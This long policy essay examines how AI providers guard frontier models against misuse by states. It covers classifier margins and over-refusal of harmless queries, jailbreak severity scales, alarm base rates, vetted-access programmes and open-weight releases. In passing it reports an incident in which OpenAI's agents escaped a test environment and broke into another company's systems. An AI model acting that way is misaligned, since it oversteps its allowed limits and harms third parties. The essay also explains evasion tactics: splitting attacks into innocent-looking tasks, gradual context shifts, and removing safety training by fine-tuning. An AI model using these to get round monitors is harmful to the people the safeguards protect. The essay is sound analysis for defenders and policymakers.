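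A company can start with broad restrictions and narrow them later, as Anthropic did with biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends that choice on the ground that misuse could be catastrophic. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and updated its training data. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that the new classifier blocks 85% fewer harmless queries. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model.

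Outsiders can't judge a margin without knowing both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards, pairs each of more than 1,010 harmful prompts with a similar harmless one and scores models on both. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but the worst possible score on the harmless prompts.

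### How serious is a jailbreak?

Companies and governments had no common way to describe how dangerous a jailbreak was, which made the argument over Amazon's report harder to settle. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale based on four criteria. In November the Frontier Model Forum released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which uses nearly the same criteria.

| Anthropic's draft | What it measures | Frontier Model Forum's term |
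|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available | Capability gain |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many different offensive tasks it works for | Capability scope |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into an attack | Ease of deployment |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique | Ease of discovery |

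Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff may raise the result if the criteria understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's technique would presumably score at or near zero for the same reason.

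Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the Forum grades each criterion from zero to three, then combines severity and likelihood into a final rating from low to critical. The capability gain score limits how much the other scores can change the rating. The article describes the two proposals as strikingly similar, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

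A common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks would help outside researchers who report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listen to his organisation, the safety non-profit FAR.AI, but dispute how severe its findings are and set their own timetables for fixing them. A common scale could narrow the disputes about severity, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to fix anything.

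The criteria also fit criminals better than states. The Forum gives its lowest score for ease of discovery to techniques that require very expensive computing, privileged access or special infrastructure. An intelligence service may have all of these. A jailbreak that only a state could find might therefore rate lower than an equally powerful one that circulates openly, even though a spy agency could use either. The emphasis on capability gain and Anthropic's discretion to raise a rating both reduce this problem.

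### Why most alarms are false

Spies are so rare among a large provider's users that even an accurate classifier will be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests, of which 10,000 come from state operators. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 95% of 10,000 = 9,500.
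- False alarms: 0.1% of 99,990,000 = 99,990, or about 100,000.
- Share of alarms that are right: 9,500 ÷ 109,490 = 8.7%.

Innocent users set off more than ten alarms for each one set off by a spy, and 500 of the spies' requests still get through.

A larger safety margin makes this ratio worse. Suppose the provider widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99% of the state requests but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It then catches 400 more state requests and wrongly flags about 400,000 more requests from other users, or about 1,000 for each extra catch. Fewer than 2% of the requests it flags now come from states.

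Whether that is acceptable depends on what the company does after an alarm. When Fable 5's classifiers are wrong, an honest programmer gets an answer from a weaker model, which is annoying but tolerable. A ban would take away the programmer's account, and a report to the authorities could do much more harm. In the first example, a provider that banned people after a single alarm would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

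This is why providers must then review whole accounts. Suppose the 10,000 state requests come from 100 accounts that send 100 requests each, and that nearly a million honest accounts also send 100 each. Each state account raises about 95 alarms, while the average honest account raises 0.1. If false alarms were random, the provider could investigate every account with five or more alarms and would find all the state accounts and almost certainly no honest ones.

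But false alarms fall mainly on people whose work resembles an attack, such as penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems. If 2,000 testers caused all the false alarms, each would raise about 50, and investigators would have 2,100 accounts to examine. Fewer than 5% of these, 100 in all, would belong to spies, but a team can work through 2,100 accounts much more easily than 109,000 alarms. It can also check whether a tester stays within one client's network or moves between the ministries of several countries.

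The rule of five alarms fails if the state spreads its 10,000 requests over 10,000 accounts, because no account would raise more than one alarm. The provider must first link the accounts, perhaps through shared payment details or similar targets, which requires stored data.

### Innocent-looking parts and dual-use work

A classifier that examines one request at a time has little to flag if an operator divides an attack into tasks that each look innocent, as GTG-1002 did. Tests of safeguards can miss the same problem. Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model can answer properly at first but stop doing so as the user gradually changes the context. iAfrica's *New Independent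 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safety startup Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Reviewing patterns of use is the best available answer, but it may miss connections between tasks that a patient intelligence service spreads over several months, because Anthropic normally keeps Fable 5's data for only 30 days.

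Dual-use work is hard to judge even when the provider sees all of it. A defender looking for weaknesses in a hospital's network and a spy preparing to break into it may send the same requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that companies ignore users' stated intentions and judge the technical substance of their requests. It rates each request by its contribution to an attack, potential harm, technical complexity, value to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Each company can choose how to weigh these factors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also tells developers to consider the benefits to defenders.

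This approach makes cover stories useless, including GTG-1002's claim to work for legitimate security firms. But it also gives honest penetration testers no way to explain themselves. Anthropic accepts that legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack only in who is doing it and with whose permission, so it expects to block such work on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". For the most dangerous tasks, then, the provider still needs to know who the user is.

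Repression is even harder to recognise from the content of a request. A state security bureau asked Claude to write a daily briefing on dissidents abroad, but a newspaper or a human rights group might ask for a very similar summary. Punto Informatico lists classifiers in Fable 5 for cyber security, biology, chemistry and distillation, none of which covers such a briefing. Scale AI's test has a similar gap, since its three subject areas are weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime. To detect surveillance of dissidents, a company has to rely mostly on the model's own refusals and on people who look at the whole account.

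### The cost to privacy

A company that judges users by what they do has to monitor them, and most of them have done nothing wrong. Before Fable 5, some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. The 30-day rule overrode those agreements and applied to all of the model's traffic, including traffic from other companies' platforms. Anthropic says it logs any human access to the data, deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and does not train models on it. According to CMOtech UK, Anthropic also expects stored data to reduce wrongful blocks, presumably because an odd request looks less suspicious beside the rest of a user's work.

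The case for keeping usage data is strongest for misuse by states. *AI Advisory*, published by JetStream Security, which sells AI security products, summarises Anthropic's explanation that some state-sponsored misuse can be detected only when classifiers examine a broad set of usage data. Monitoring also protects customers whose keys have been stolen.

But the stored conversations are worth stealing, and a foreign intelligence service could break in to get them. American authorities could also order the company to hand over some of them. An exiled journalist might fear either possibility.

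Anthropic has looked for a compromise. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that new enterprise safeguards can protect customers as well as a zero-retention policy would, while still letting the company police misuse. According to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers them to organisations whose privacy or legal duties make it difficult to let the company hold their data. This should help hospitals and banks, but the safeguards are not intended for individual users.

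### Filters built for criminals and extremists

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, but not states, make biological weapons. The companies therefore aimed their safeguards at extremists. That focus makes some sense for biological weapons, because a state can employ its own biologists, but less for espionage, where an intelligence service with plenty of skilled hackers still gains speed and scale from a model, as GTG-20006 did.

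In August 2025, weeks before Anthropic detected GTG-1002, Stein-Perlman considered misuse through an API a relatively small problem and worried more about stolen weights. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, but he found that Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing and that xAI's claims were dubious. The strongest filters have improved since then.

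Later evidence is encouraging but limited. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the company partly credits the models' safeguards. However, Fable was on sale for less than three months of the period the report covers.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an outside test of models from different companies. The testers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. Safeguards varied widely, but the testers found no universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who relies on recombining known techniques would probably fail against either. But a state can pay specialists to spend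 months looking for a new technique, and it has good reason to keep what they find secret.

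## The case for limiting the strongest models to vetted users

If a company doubts that its filters would stop a well-funded state, it can keep its most dangerous models from the public and give them first to people who defend software. Most of the debate is about cyber security, because so much security work can help both attackers and defenders.

The argument for limiting access depends on defenders getting a model before attackers do. If they get it months earlier, they can use the time to find and fix many flaws. Once a software maker's customers have installed the fix for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw against them, however good the attacker's model is. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attackers have the easier job, because a spy needs only one way into a ministry's network, while defenders have to find the flaws, write fixes and get them installed everywhere.

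Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made this case on 7 April, when the company gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic expected that others would soon have similar models and might not care who used them.

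The other half of the argument is that safeguards are too weak for a general release. Anthropic repeated this on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), writing that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had good enough safeguards. A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. This was less of a reversal than it seems, because Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's wide safety margin meant that defenders still needed vetted access for much of their work.

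The argument is much weaker for surveillance and propaganda. The Malian intelligence platform needed ordinary programming, which any good public model can do. Giving dissidents the model first also wouldn't let them develop a protection equivalent to a software fix.

### From a delayed feature to no release

The mildest restraint is to release a model but hold back one feature. For example, Anthropic lets approved security firms sell finished work done with a less restricted Claude, but it does not yet approve products that let their customers prompt the model directly.

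A company can also release two versions of a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or offer access through a product that restricts what users can ask the model to do. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a tool called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. This argument assumes that customers submit their own code, but a spy could submit stolen code and receive the same list of flaws.

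Vetted access is stricter, since only the approved group can use the model or its less restricted version. Allowing only internal use is stricter still. It keeps the model from foreign governments, unless someone steals it, but also from outside defenders. Accidents can still happen, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

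The strictest option is not to release the model, or to stop building it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared the safety policies of twelve companies. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold, and also during development if the model reaches the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached either threshold.

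### How vetting works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the checks in unusual detail. An individual needs a physical passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and how they will use Claude. Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems, so a firm that works for clients must apply separately for each service it sells.

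Applicants who want to carry out simulated attacks must supply more evidence. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent client reference or similar document. These checks should stop a hastily created front company, but an intelligence service could still set up a real testing firm, hire certified staff and wait a year.

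The programme has had three levels since October 2026:

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

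Anthropic tested how much each access level allows by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage cyber operations, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without approval, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, which is effectively the same success rate as with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

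At the first level, the filters still provide most of the protection, and an impostor who gains access gets fairly little help with an attack. At the second level, the filters offered no protection in this test. If Anthropic approves the wrong firm, it has to rely on the firm's own security rules and on detecting the misuse afterwards.

To spot misuse, Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data unless they already have an exemption. To make stolen access less useful, it also requires them to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team organisations must run background checks and use devices they control. They vouch for these controls themselves, though Anthropic's software enforces some of the limits on keys and user numbers.

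Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The programme's instructions give no expiry date for approvals. Instead, Anthropic reassesses members when new models come out, as it did in October, and leaves their settings for older models in place. Adding a fixed renewal date would help Anthropic notice when a member has changed its owners or its line of work.

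### What Project Glasswing achieved

Glasswing began with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic looked for code that could cause catastrophic harm if compromised. It estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

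The first results came in an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

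By October, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws and Anthropic had found 5,500 in its own scans. More than 33,000 of these had been rated high or critical so far. The partners' figure is rough because it comes from 33 survey reports and organisations sorted their findings differently. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

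Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 fixes, about 7% of the flaws found. The count probably misses some fixes, since developers don't always announce them. But fixes do lag behind reports. In May, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, partly because many reports were recent. Several volunteer maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

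The weakest point in the case for giving defenders a head start is that they may not fix the flaws they find in time. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and any flaw unfixed by then will still be open to attack. Anthropic and its partners also hold growing lists of unfixed flaws, which a foreign intelligence service would very much like to steal. The head start helps much more if funding goes into writing and installing fixes as well as finding flaws. Anthropic has moved in this direction with a $35 million fund of Claude credits for securing open-source software.

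The group of users has also grown well beyond the original partners. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the verification programme and moved its members to the top level. An independent researcher on a paid plan can now apply for Defense Access to a Mythos model, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

### OpenAI's programmes and the limits on Astra

OpenAI's early programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, vetted security researchers and organisations before admitting them. To show how vetted access differs, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit for a published flaw to confirm that a fix works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or flags the chat, and OpenAI directs the user to apply to the programme. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI gave vetted security teams a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

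OpenAI later brought this work together under the name Daybreak, which since August has had two levels. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and provides general models with adjusted safeguards. Daybreak Red provides models OpenAI trained specifically for finding flaws and testing exploits. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in OpenAI's own test of security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while the Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, complied with 95.0%. TechRadar could not verify the figures. If they are right, admitting someone to Red matters far more than admitting them to Blue.

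OpenAI applied stricter limits to GPT-6 Astra. In August it could not rule out that the unreleased model might be able to attack well-defended targets from start to finish, and it paused work related to Astra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In September it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber security. It released the model but gave only a small group of testers its full cyber abilities. On 5 November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes this version as built to keep vulnerability research "in scope", which in security testing means within the agreed targets.

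European defenders have had some success with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA, Ukraine's digital ministry and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and developers have published fixes for all of them. CERT Polska found six in the operating system of MikroTik routers, and confirmed that the maker's fixes prevented attacks it had already observed. The Polish result is better evidence than a large count of flaws, because someone was carrying out those attacks. But the Polish researchers directed the work and tested the findings themselves, so it's hard to say how much the model added.

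### Who gets to be trusted

Security firms and large software makers are fairly easy to vet. Governments are harder, because the same state often defends its own networks and attacks others'. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, which also spies. Anthropic accepts applications from government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to test them. It asks them to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test. This rule is sensible, but an allied agency could learn a technique in an authorised test and later use it elsewhere, perhaps with another model.

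The countries in the June expansion were all friendly to the United States. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list that includes Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Excluded countries still benefit when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, if their users install the update. But the expansion does not protect software that only they use, such as a locally written tax system, and a hostile state with its own strong model could search that software for flaws.

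Limiting access can also leave US allies without the strongest models. When the US government began to ease its export control order on Anthropic's models in late June 2026, a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while other domestic and international partners waited. Anthropic needed the government's approval, so it could not freely choose who went first. A foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must also accept a review involving the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve.

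Vetting also raises the question of whether a private firm should choose who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can find flaws faster than a rival without it, so the AI company's choices can decide which of them succeeds. AI companies can reply that somebody has to choose as soon as a dangerous model exists, and that the developer knows most about what it can do. This argument justifies a temporary role better than a permanent one. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run such projects.

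### Leaks and marketing

Every new partner is another place where access can leak, through a stolen key or a dishonest employee. Suppose each of 200 organisations independently has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its access. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With the original 50 or so partners, it would be about 40%. The 1% is only illustrative, but the calculation helps explain why Anthropic limits users and keys more strictly at the higher levels. A company can cut off leaked access once it notices, which it can't do with stolen weights. AI companies can also leak information themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that, weeks before launching Mythos, Anthropic accidentally made public a draft post describing the model as far ahead of others in cyber capabilities.

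Critics suspect that such descriptions are also meant to sell the product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos, but OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users about a month later, according to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026). Either OpenAI came to share the concern or it saw that limiting access helps sell a model. The timing of Mythos's June expansion adds to the suspicion. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) reports that it came a day after Anthropic revealed it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing.

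Praise from partners isn't enough to show that Mythos Preview is dangerous, since a firm like Cisco sells security products and benefits when customers feel urgency. Results from organizations with less to sell are more convincing. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and the model found real flaws for Mozilla's developers to fix. The danger was probably real, and announcing it was probably also good for business. Outside tests before a restricted release would help customers and governments judge how much of the announcement to believe.

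### Preferential access for defenders

Both companies now say that defenders need much wider access than a small group of partners can provide. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion for subsidised models, training and technical support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which covers essential services in the United States and abroad. Subsidies and training matter because a water utility may pass every check but be unable to pay for the model, or lack staff who know how to act on its findings.

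Wider access makes vetting harder, since a company can examine 50 organisations closely but not hundreds of thousands. Products like Claude Security are probably the best solution. They let a hospital find and fix flaws in its own systems without giving the hospital, or anyone who steals its password, a model that will attack other people's systems on request. Professional testers still need direct access, but there are far fewer of them, so the company can check them properly.

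## The case for selling and publishing widely

Advocates of openness object to vetting customers. They argue that a company that decides who may use the strongest models gains power over everyone else, and that the world is safer when many people share that power. Some would be satisfied if companies sold to almost anyone and cut off customers who misuse the model. OpenAI comes close to this with its ordinary models. Meta goes further by publishing the weights of some of its models.

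In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg makes the fullest case for selling and publishing models widely. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, he argues that a single owner of a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had such systems, they would use them to find and fix their own weaknesses. He concludes that the long-term answer to misuse "isn't to withhold capabilities".

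### Influence, substitutes and independence

One argument for wide distribution is that it gives the supplier's country influence. Zuckerberg wants the leading AI systems to "encode our values" and thinks the best way to achieve this is to spread American models as widely as possible. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) similarly called for "leading open models founded on American values" and for exports of American AI technology to allies, and warned that countries the United States did not supply would turn to its rivals. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that export controls on chips give the Chinese market to Huawei. Zuckerberg disagrees and wants the controls to continue, because he thinks they have slowed foreign laboratories.

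Wide sales can also fund a supplier's work investigating misuse and publishing threat reports, and each customer it turns away may buy from a supplier that does neither. This argument is plausible, but the revenue also pays for more capable models, and nothing obliges a company to spend any of it on safety.

Refusals can drive customers to other models. In the clearest example, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026, because closed models restrict cyber security work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). This suggests that a customer with an urgent need can switch quickly. How much a spy agency loses by switching depends on how good the alternatives are.

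Woodward and Rogoyski describe a slower version of the same effect. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation satellites, even though most European governments were American allies. By analogy, every refusal gives other governments a reason to pay for models that American companies can't supervise. But the satellites took many years to build, so a refusal can still delay those governments.

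Small countries have a more immediate reason to want open models, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. After the American order that took Anthropic's models off the market in June, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, has used the slogan "Frontier AI in your hands". Chinese developers make the same offer on a larger scale. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* describes Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading the race in open-weight models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed gives its developer only a temporary lead.

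Chinese models offer a country less secure independence than they appear to. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict its companies' future models, perhaps after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A country that relied on these models would keep the copies it had but stop receiving better ones.

A small ministry could afford the hardware. Meta's latest open model, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes. Meta says the model runs on two Apple desktop computers, which can have 512 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need six such machines if stored the same way. A spy agency that wanted to keep its requests off other people's computers could afford either setup.

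Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. They can study its internal workings, test it for as long as they like and train it further to see what changes. Zuckerberg compares this to open-source software, which he says has proven more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. The comparison holds better for finding flaws than for fixing them. A programmer can read and correct a faulty line of code, but a researcher who discovers that a model gives dangerous answers can't correct it by reading hundreds of billions of numbers. Even if someone releases a corrected version, users who want the dangerous answers can keep the old one.

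The argument about balance of power is weakest when a government turns a model on its own people. Mali's intelligence service has the country's phone records and can have people arrested. A journalist in Bamako with the same model has neither advantage. Zuckerberg recognises tyranny as a risk, and his remedy is a private mode in which even Meta can't see what users do. That would protect the journalist, but also an intelligence officer with an account, because Meta could no longer do the monitoring that led OpenAI and Anthropic to most of their known cases. The essay also says that AI companies should help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which would be hard to do in private mode.

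### What publication gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them or correct mistakes in other people's copies. The model's training to refuse is the only one of the developer's safeguards included in the download.

Safety training is cheap to remove from open models. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed it from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities. A user does this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on chosen examples, in this case of a model complying with harmful requests. Today's open models are far larger and cost more to retrain, but a state could afford it.

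Licences are the other restraint. The Llama 4 licence, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, forbids removing the model's safety measures or using it for warfare, espionage and other military purposes. To enforce these terms, Meta would have to discover the breach and sue in a court whose orders the user could not ignore. A bank or an American arms manufacturer has reason to fear such a lawsuit, but the Chinese army does not. Enforcement used to be unclear even for ordinary users. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published their rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

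Commercial terms are easier to enforce, because a cloud company that advertises a model can't easily hide from its developer. Under the licence for Muse Spark Open, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The licence also lets developers distil smaller models from it, which fits Zuckerberg's view that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. DeepSeek's permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, set no revenue limit.

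### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known case of a foreign military adapting an American open model is ChatBIT, a tool that research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army built on Meta's Llama. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported it in November 2024. According to the same report in the Ghanaian Times, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, had described the tool in a paper that June. They started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the tool was meant to help gather intelligence and support decisions in military operations. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

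Meta replied that the use was "unauthorized" and broke its policy, as PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* reports. It also argued that an "outdated" version of Llama mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI. The second argument is stronger, because an experimental chatbot built on an old, fairly small model is weak evidence of military harm. But the licence still failed to stop a user it was meant to exclude, and Meta learned of the breach only after the researchers had published their work. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could have prevented it, given how closely Chinese and American scientists collaborate. "Can you keep them (China) out of the cookie jar? No," he told Reuters, as quoted in Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

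Days later, Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) presented this as a way to promote global security and establish American leadership. Meta's intended uses included planning logistics, tracking terrorist finances and strengthening cyber defences. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extended the offer to allies in Europe and Asia and to NATO and EU institutions. The ban on military use therefore still applied mainly to governments outside that group, including those least likely to obey it. Meta also pointed out that governments can run Llama without sending sensitive data through another company, which matters to allied ministries and presumably mattered to the researchers behind ChatBIT.

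Meta, the most prominent American advocate of openness, has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). After developers received Llama 4 poorly, Meta launched its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. It returned to open weights in August with the small Muse Glimmer, then published Muse Spark Open in October while keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that the company generally keeps its most advanced models closed for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). He expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and considers that a good thing.

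The Llama case probably matters less now as a warning about American companies. In 2024, Chinese military researchers had reason to want an American model, but today they can choose from several strong Chinese ones. The case is still a good guide to what Moonshot or Mistral can expect when a foreign army wants to use their models.

### Precautions before publication

A developer can't undo publication, so it has to take most of its precautions beforehand, and the obvious one is to test the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be open, then tested it and found that it met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Meta reports strong safeguards in every risk category it measured.

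If the user is a hostile state, what the model can do without those safeguards matters more. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure this by fine-tuning the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It judged that the result still fell short of its "High" capability threshold. Every developer of a powerful open model should run a test like this, though a state might train the model for longer than OpenAI did.

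Both companies judged their own results. Zuckerberg has promised Meta's independent directors the power to approve the criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them, which adds an internal check at a company he controls. Outside checks are less certain. According to two sources cited by The Straits Times, the Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released, through its voluntary safety tests.

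Delaying the release of a model's weights gives outsiders some time to test it and prepare. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published their assessment on 23 July, so defenders had at least a few days' warning before the deadline. On 10 August, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported, Meta promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". It did so 66 days later.

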